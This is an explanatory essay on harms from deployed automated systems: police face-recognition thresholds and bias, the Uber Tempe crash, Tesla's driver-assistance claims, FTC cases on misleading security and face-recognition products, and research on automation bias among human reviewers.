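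Professor Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether face recognition is useful only to those who accept racial and gender bias. The laboratory's figures suggest that, with good photographs, it can also be useful to those who don't. Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than 90% of the false positives and keeps 98.4% of the true matches. At 0.85 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, although Black women still had the highest false positive rate. It's unclear from the accounts of the decision whether anyone considered a setting between the old threshold and the higher one.

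### How many of the lost matches were true

The forces' complaint would be a strong one if most of the lost matches had been correct. The fall from 56% to 14% can't settle this, because it counts every potential match, right or wrong. Two very different sets of (invented) numbers fit it equally well, per 100 searches:

| Possibility | True matches before | False matches before | True matches after | False matches after |
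|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false matches lost | 15 | 41 | 13 | 1 |
| Mostly true matches lost | 50 | 6 | 14 | 0 |

In both rows, the total falls from 56 to 14. In the first, the higher threshold removes 2 true matches and 40 false ones, so returning to the lower threshold was a bad decision. In the second, it removes 36 true matches and 6 false ones, so the police's complaint is reasonable. To tell which case applies, we would need to know how often the person in the picture is in the database, and how often the software finds the right face at each setting on real police images.

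The laboratory's test supports the first row only if real images score like the test images. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the true matches in the test, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their results. But a true match on a blurred CCTV still might score 0.82 instead of 0.95, and a higher threshold would then remove many more true matches. The forces may therefore have been right about their own images, even if their complaint looks weak against the test results.

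Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* puts the force's match rate at about 2%. If the share is similar elsewhere, most of the faces returned in 56% of searches did not lead to a match. But this is one force, it may count a "match" differently, and an operator may fail to confirm a true match because the picture is too poor.

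To answer the question, the police could have taken the searches that returned nothing during the month at the higher threshold, rerun them at the old setting, and recorded how many of the extra faces were the right person. That would have taken some work, since an investigation can last for months, but a sample of a few hundred searches would have been enough to distinguish between the two rows. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote give the number of searches with potential matches and the forces' complaints, but not the number of correct matches.

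The share of searches that return a possible match seems to have risen since then. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's account of the police inspectorate's figures, 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one. That figure may also cover other databases and software, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56%.

### Leads, not evidence

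The Home Office argues in its defence that a potential match is only intelligence and that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police look for other evidence before acting on it. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

This is a serious argument. If reviewers catch nearly all the false matches, each one costs little more than the time needed to check it, so the cost rule can justify a low threshold. For example, suppose checking a false match costs 1, investigating an innocent person costs 500, and missing a true match costs 100 (invented numbers again). If the reviewers catch 98% of false matches, the average cost of one is 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11, and the police should follow up any face with more than a 10% chance of being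 the right person. If the reviewers catch only 80%, the average cost is 101 and the best threshold is 50%. A force that counts only its officers' time as the cost of a false match would set the threshold at 1%.

So the defence depends on how good the reviewers are, and the laboratory didn't measure that. According to its report, correction by operators was outside the scope of the test. Reviewers may find the task difficult, because they see only the faces that the software has picked out as the most similar among millions.

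The same score can also be weaker evidence of a correct match for some groups than for others. Suppose that one search in ten is for someone who is in the database, and that the software performs as it did in the test at a threshold of 0.80. Out of 1,000 searches for white people, it returns about 99 correct matches and fewer than one false one. Out of 1,000 searches for Black women, it returns about 99 correct matches and 89 false ones. Almost half of the matches for Black women are therefore false, so an officer should trust them much less than the matches for white people, even though all of them passed the same threshold.

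Even very good reviewers wouldn't remove this difference unless they were better with some groups than with others. If they catch 95% of false matches in every group, there is much less harm, but it is distributed in the same proportions. The rate for Black women falls from 990 to about 50 per 10,000 searches, and the rate for white people from 4 to 0.2.

The absence of reported wrongful arrests suggests that they aren't common, since forces would probably have heard about at least a few from defence lawyers if they were. But forces can only report mistakes they notice, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. A police inspection in November 2026 also found that some investigators didn't know facial recognition results were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks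 Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

False matches affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, meaning people the police have detained before, whether or not a court ever convicted them. These people don't choose the threshold, and they may never learn that a search returned their photograph.

### The replacement

The police could have raised the threshold at any time without buying anything. They could also have used newer software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes the police's version as about five years old. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version.

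The Home Office has bought a different product, from Idemia, after an open procurement that included tests of the bidders' software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the product's results on the same volunteers' pictures. Idemia's scores use a different scale, on which no stranger scored above 3,051 and no true match below 3,981, so any threshold between those numbers gives no errors of either kind for any group.

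By 2025, then, better software could have avoided most of the old software's errors on good photographs. It is less clear how long that had been true, or how much sooner the police could have switched. The software bought to replace it has also been slow to come into use. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early in 2026 and expected the software to be in use that year. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which the Home Office published on 4 November, now says it will be available for forces to roll out "from next year". The document also promises a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition.

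The same announcement describes the new software as "without bias", which claims more than the test showed. Outside the error-free range, error rates differed by race. At a threshold low enough to produce false positives in 5% of searches, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though with so few volunteers that gap could be due to chance. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches, the software missed 7.5% of Black people and 2.6% of Asian people, a difference that probably isn't due to chance. The laboratory found the error-free range from the scores for these particular images, so a new set of people would probably give a somewhat narrower one.

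Neither test used blurred CCTV stills or a database of 19 million images. Under those conditions some strangers will probably score higher than some true matches, so the police will again have to decide how many false matches to accept for each additional suspect they find.

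## Releasing, selling and placing a system

Whoever builds or buys a system still has to decide when to start using it, what to tell people about it and where to put it. Waiting costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, and a modest description attracts fewer customers. The best evidence on how these pressures lead to harm comes from cars, because they record a lot of data that American investigators can obtain after a crash.

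### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat behind the wheel as the operator, to take over if the software failed.

The software used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary.

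The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
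| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
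| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres away, and at 39 mph when it hit her. Most of the slowdown was for a planned right turn. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software then tracked her for 4.4 seconds without ever predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

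### What Uber could have changed

The software's unstable classification of Herzberg comes closest to a technical limit. The NTSB calls identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system, and the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. But when Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the new version recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and had been studying the crash for six months, so the result probably makes the new software look better than it was. It still suggests that the limit was temporary, and that Uber was testing at 45 mph on public roads before it had dealt with the problem.

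Discarding her earlier positions was a design decision. Something that has just crossed one lane will probably cross the next, whether it is a bicycle or a vehicle, so the wrong label would have mattered much less if the software had kept those positions. Uber changed the design after the crash.

Uber also decided not to provide for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software never treated crossing the road as such a person's goal. It could infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross roads in this way. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that did so, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

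Suppressing the braking was a decision about a technical problem. When a hazard called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the software waited one second to check that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over. It didn't warn the operator that this second had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software didn't use it to make the impact less severe.

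Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which was reasonable because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions, though the NTSB doesn't say how many followed sudden braking. But people outside the car bore most of the risk from dangers the car missed.

One might think that removing the one-second delay would have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it wouldn't have been enough. When the delay began, the car was doing 19.3 metres per second and had about 22.3 metres to go. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared gives an impact speed of

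√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so even without the delay it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. Changing only the build-up limit would have helped even less, because the delay would have left almost no time to brake. Neither choice looks like a cause unless both are changed together. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20.

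The standard Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Again there was a technical reason, since the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help by December 2018, but it had chosen to test on public roads before solving them.

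Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, also recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot.

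Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made note-taking easier and that the change let it run more test cars. This decision is the clearest sign of economic pressure in the case, because no technical problem prompted it. A second person could have shouted a warning or noticed that the first wasn't looking at the road.

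### The operator and the safety culture

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same part of the road during an earlier lap. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

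The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight. Unlike California, which required a permit, Arizona let companies test a car with a person inside without applying first.

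The counterfactual test doesn't support that ranking, because an attentive operator and Volvo's brakes would each probably have prevented the death. People are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, so Uber should have expected its operators' attention to lapse. It had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and had dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

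The NTSB's finding of an "inadequate safety culture" rests partly on evidence separate from the failures it is meant to explain. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management. The company also required drug tests but seldom carried them out, and it never tested the operator, even after the crash. Since the NTSB found no sign that drugs affected her driving, this lapse didn't contribute to the death, which makes it better evidence of a general habit of neglecting safety.

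Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone. They also argued that a crash would eventually happen with only one employee in the car.

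Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

### What Tesla calls its software

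Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks of training, and Tesla's customers do a similar job without that training. Tesla sells driver assistance called Autopilot and a more capable version called Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Both need a driver who pays attention the whole time. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opens Tesla Probe After Crashes Involving FSD*, Tesla has repeatedly said that the system can't drive itself. The name "Full Self-Driving" still gives customers a reason to think that they don't need to supervise it.

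In December 2025 a California administrative judge ruled that the name "Full Self-Driving" was plainly false and that "Autopilot" was part of a pattern of misleading customers through vague language, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. Tesla objected that no customer had complained. The judge replied that the regulator didn't need to show that anyone had been harmed.

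The NTSB cites research suggesting that names like Autopilot, and similar ones from Nissan and Volvo, add to public confusion about what cars can do. It is harder to show that these names cause crashes, because one would have to know what a particular driver believed and whether a plainer name would have changed that belief.

The best-known lawsuit doesn't settle this either. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), but in August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible.

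Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters object mainly to the punitive part. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a brief to the appeals court, described in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), that the jury itself held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its own brief, described in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard. The appeal was pending when the Chamber filed its brief in July 2026.

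The 33% is a way of dividing a bill, not a measure of how much of the harm a better Tesla would have prevented.

### Red lights and glare

Blaming the driver is less convincing when the car does something no sensible driver would expect. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the investigation, lists 58 reports, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most of the reports, the cars went through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

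At least some of the cars seem to have stopped properly at a red light and then driven off while it was still red. A driver who sees the car stop has good reason to relax, and may have only a moment to react when it starts again. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers have enough time to supervise FSD when it moves suddenly. Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault.

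By September 2026 the number of reports had risen to about 80, according to Sina, but the investigation was still in its preliminary stage and NHTSA had not ordered a recall. These numbers don't give a failure rate because they leave out the red lights the cars handled correctly.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how Tesla's driving software handles poor visibility. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or something similar may have impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall.

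Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone, although bright light can dazzle them. No one knows whether radar would have prevented these nine crashes. Tesla's defenders argue that cameras work much like human eyes and will keep improving with more data, while critics answer that software can't recover what a blinded camera never recorded. A more modest change would be to warn the driver sooner. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the software that detects impaired cameras might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Preventing the other six would probably have required something else, such as another sensor or a rule against using FSD in those conditions.

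NHTSA also suspects that it hasn't heard about every crash, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in heavily redacted federal records. Autopilot or FSD was engaged in those crashes, but that doesn't mean it was responsible. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported that investigators had confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash overrode FSD.

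Tesla will soon have fewer drivers to blame for crashes, because its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### The cost of waiting

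Carmakers' best argument for releasing early is that people drive badly, so delay also leads to deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the strongest evidence for this. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). If that is right, keeping Waymo's cars off the road would have led to more injury crashes.

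The figure is Waymo's own, and it is an average. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it gives over half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

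A self-driving car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still drive badly in construction zones. Limiting it to the roads where it drives well keeps most of the benefit, so the choice is rarely between releasing a system everywhere and not releasing it at all.

Tesla makes a similar argument with weaker numbers. According to Sina, it reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, better than the average human driver. Critics reply that people use FSD mostly on easy roads. To see how much this can matter, suppose that both people and software have 0.1 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.4 in cities. If software does 90% of its miles on highways and people do 40%, the averages are:

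- Software: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13
- People: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28

The software looks more than twice as safe, although it is exactly as dangerous on any given road. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation and calls Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete.

The argument from delay would be a poor defence of what Uber did. Putting two people in each car would have slowed its testing somewhat, and fixing the radar interference took a few months at most. Even someone who expects self-driving cars to save many thousands of lives could accept that delay, particularly since the crash stopped Uber's road tests for nine months.

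### Claims about accuracy

Buyers of security systems usually know even less about what they are getting than car owners do, since a school or a shop can't easily test a scanner before paying for it. In late 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, brought two cases about how such systems were advertised.

Evolv sells AI-powered walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums. They use electromagnetic sensors, so they aren't machine vision, but the company sold them in much the same way as machine vision systems are sold. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless objects. In one school they missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and they also flagged laptops and water bottles. No scanner of this kind is perfect, so some of these errors came from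 technical limits. Telling schools otherwise was a commercial choice, and it may have led some of them to drop other precautions.

IntelliVision claimed that the face-recognition software it sells had no racial or gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim about bias, and it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. Altered copies can help software handle changes in lighting, but they don't increase the number of people in the training data.

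### Where the cameras go

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what can happen when a buyer doesn't check. Between 2012 and 2020 it used face recognition in hundreds of its shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

The FTC's complaint of December 2023 described failures at nearly every step. Rite Aid built its list of tens of thousands of people partly from blurred security footage and pictures taken on employees' phones. It didn't test the software's accuracy before using it or ask the supplier for test results, and it didn't track false positives afterwards. The software once matched a single picture to customers more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Most of those alerts must have been wrong, and Rite Aid could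 have discovered this just by counting them.

The location of the cameras added to the harm. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system ((0.6/0.2) / (0.4/0.8) = 6).

This produces unequal harm even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The expected number of false matches is the number of people scanned multiplied by the false positive rate. Suppose that the rate is 1 in 10,000 for every group, and that cameras scan 600,000 innocent customers in one set of neighbourhoods and 100,000 in another of the same size:

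- 600,000 × 1/10,000 = 60 false matches
- 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false matches

A test of the software would correctly find no demographic differential. If the error rate is also twice as high for the people the cameras scan more often, the gap grows from 6:1 to 12:1. Something like this may have happened at Rite Aid, where the FTC found that false positives were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

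Rite Aid told Reuters in 2020 that it had chosen the shops by their records of theft and by crime data, and that race had played no part. That may be true, since a shop with a lot of theft has more reason to install cameras, but the extra cameras still wrongly match more neighbours who have stolen nothing. Similarly, a police van with a face-recognition camera will produce more false matches if officers park it where more people pass or leave it there for longer, because it scans more people.

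### Orders that changed something

California's ruling against Tesla had the clearest effect. The judge's decision included a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the regulator delayed the suspension to give the company time to comply. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and labelled FSD as "supervised", so the regulator dropped the suspension. The threat to sales in a large market led Tesla to change its wording within about two months, although the regulator had been pursuing the matter since 2022.

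The $243 million verdict is less of a threat because it equals about one day of Tesla's 2024 revenue, and the company doesn't have to change anything while it appeals.

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, and this may prompt them to fix problems. Tesla reported the fatal crash in the visibility investigation on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on the update to its camera-impairment software the next day. Writing the report seems to have made somebody at Tesla deal with the problem, though the timing could be a coincidence. Tesla also took action at the Joppa intersection after the incidents there came to NHTSA's attention.

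The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and told it to delete the images and any software developed from them. But the company had already switched its cameras off in 2020, when Reuters was investigating them. The reporters protected its customers more than the ban did, since the ban came more than three years later and the company closed its last shops in 2025.

Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, so it loses money if customers who feel deceived leave. IntelliVision may no longer make claims about accuracy or bias unless competent testing supports them. Neither order sets a minimum accuracy, so both companies may keep selling systems that make many mistakes, as long as they don't misrepresent how well the systems work.

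## People who check the machine's output

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person. School staff look at the gun alert, an officer compares the two faces, and a driver is supposed to watch the road. Companies and police forces often answer criticism by saying that a person checks the system, so it matters how many errors that person catches.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to combine people with machines, uses the term "human oversight" for an arrangement in which the machine makes a prediction and a person who has seen it accepts or rejects it. The person may also have information the machine lacks, such as where a suspect was on the night of the crime. A checker who has only the machine's inputs can still help, but has much less information.

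### Wrong advice about mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten grades were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

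| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the software's advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got only 45.5% of cases right. That figure is rough because there were only five radiologists in this group. When the advice was correct, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that observed its radiologists only in those cases could not tell which of them to rely on when the software was wrong.

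People would have misread some of the twelve mammograms without any advice, so the advice didn't cause every mistake. The researchers also gave wrong advice much more often than a commercial product should. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how people respond to wrong advice, but not of how often it harms patients.

### Errors too rare to notice

A more accurate system is harder to check in one respect, because its errors are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, so the volunteers missed more targets even though the targets were no harder to see.

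Time pressure adds to this. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a careful check takes five minutes. The checker then spends over eight hours for each error found, while a colleague who approves everything after a glance is also right 99% of the time and gets through far more work. A manager can easily see who is slower. The errors that the faster colleague lets through may take months to appear, if anyone ever traces them back. (The Uber operator who was watching a television show had much the same job, with a worse penalty for missing something.)

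Some reliance on the machine is reasonable. If a system is more accurate than the person checking it, deferring to it will usually give the right answer. But the checker is there to catch the cases where the system is wrong, and a habit of deferring is least useful in those cases.

### Trying to make checkers more careful

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second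 73.3%.

The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat. It clearly didn't make the doctors immune.

Requiring reviewers to correct the mistakes they flag can also backfire. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review annotations suggested by AI, and required only some of them to make corrections. Those people put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. The same could happen in workplaces where rejecting the machine's answer means filling in a form. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers couldn't assign scepticism at random, so sceptics may just be more careful.

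Another idea is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first seems to make people more attached to their own view, which helps only if that view is good.

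### Losing the skill

A checker needs to be able to do the job without the machine, and using the machine may erode that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor had the software's help. The study compares examinations done in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without its help in the three months after.

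Before, doctors working alone found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Experienced doctors would be unlikely to lose so much skill in three months, and something else may have changed. The study had no comparison group of centres that never used the software. After the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the software made doctors worse even while it was running, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The result justifies a longer study with a comparison group, but it doesn't yet establish that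 using AI makes doctors less skilled at finding adenomas themselves.

### Dividing the work

Adding a person can still help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to lower the score when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

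The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much more capable since. If the pattern still holds, having a person review every answer now makes the results worse in more tasks.

It may work better to give the machine and the person the cases each is good at. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, simulated this on old mammograms. Alone, the AI system was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it decided only the 63% of cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist, the two together found more cancers than the radiologist alone (sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points) and raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose by 1.0 point). Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

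Punzi and colleagues would call that arrangement "learn to abstain" rather than oversight. The person never reviews the machine's confident answers, so nobody will catch the ones that are wrong.

The Swedish MASAI trial of over 100,000 women tested a related arrangement on real patients. Software sorted mammograms by risk, sent most of them to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial did not compare the combination with the software alone, but it shows that radiologists can gain more from AI's help than they lose to automation bias.

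### A search that returns look-alikes

Checking a face match is harder than checking most other outputs. If the suspect isn't in the database, the top result is the stranger who looks most like him by the software's measure, and that stranger will probably look like him to a person too.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check the software's results. They used passport-screening software to produce lists of candidates from a large database, and asked people to find the right face in the list, if it was there. For adult faces, people made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group.

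That suggests practice alone doesn't help much. An officer who approves a false match often never finds out that it was false, so he has little chance to learn from the mistake. Face software has improved greatly since 2015 and returns the right person far more often when he is in the database, but when he isn't, better software may return a stranger who looks more like him.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

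In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), he lives more than 300 miles from the restaurant and had never visited the city. He was later cleared and is now suing.

Police ran a grainy picture of the suspect through a face-search system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for the whole state, and the system returned Dillon as a possible match. No software can reliably identify someone from a bad enough picture, so this step may have involved a technical limit. But people chose to search with that picture and decided what to do with the result.

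Police then showed two witnesses a line-up of Dillon's photograph and similar ones, and both picked him, according to Biometric Update. The police cite these identifications in their defence, since the match was then not their only evidence. Dillon's lawyers reply in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the false match tainted the line-up and that the resulting warrant application was defective.

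Dillon also had an alibi. When police arrested him, he told them he had been over 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the face match was the key evidence police used against that alibi. They should have used the alibi to test the match instead. The software has no information about where a man was on a particular evening, but phone or bank records might have settled the question before anyone applied for a warrant. Checking them required no new technology, so by the counterfactual test the missing check was a human cause of the arrest.

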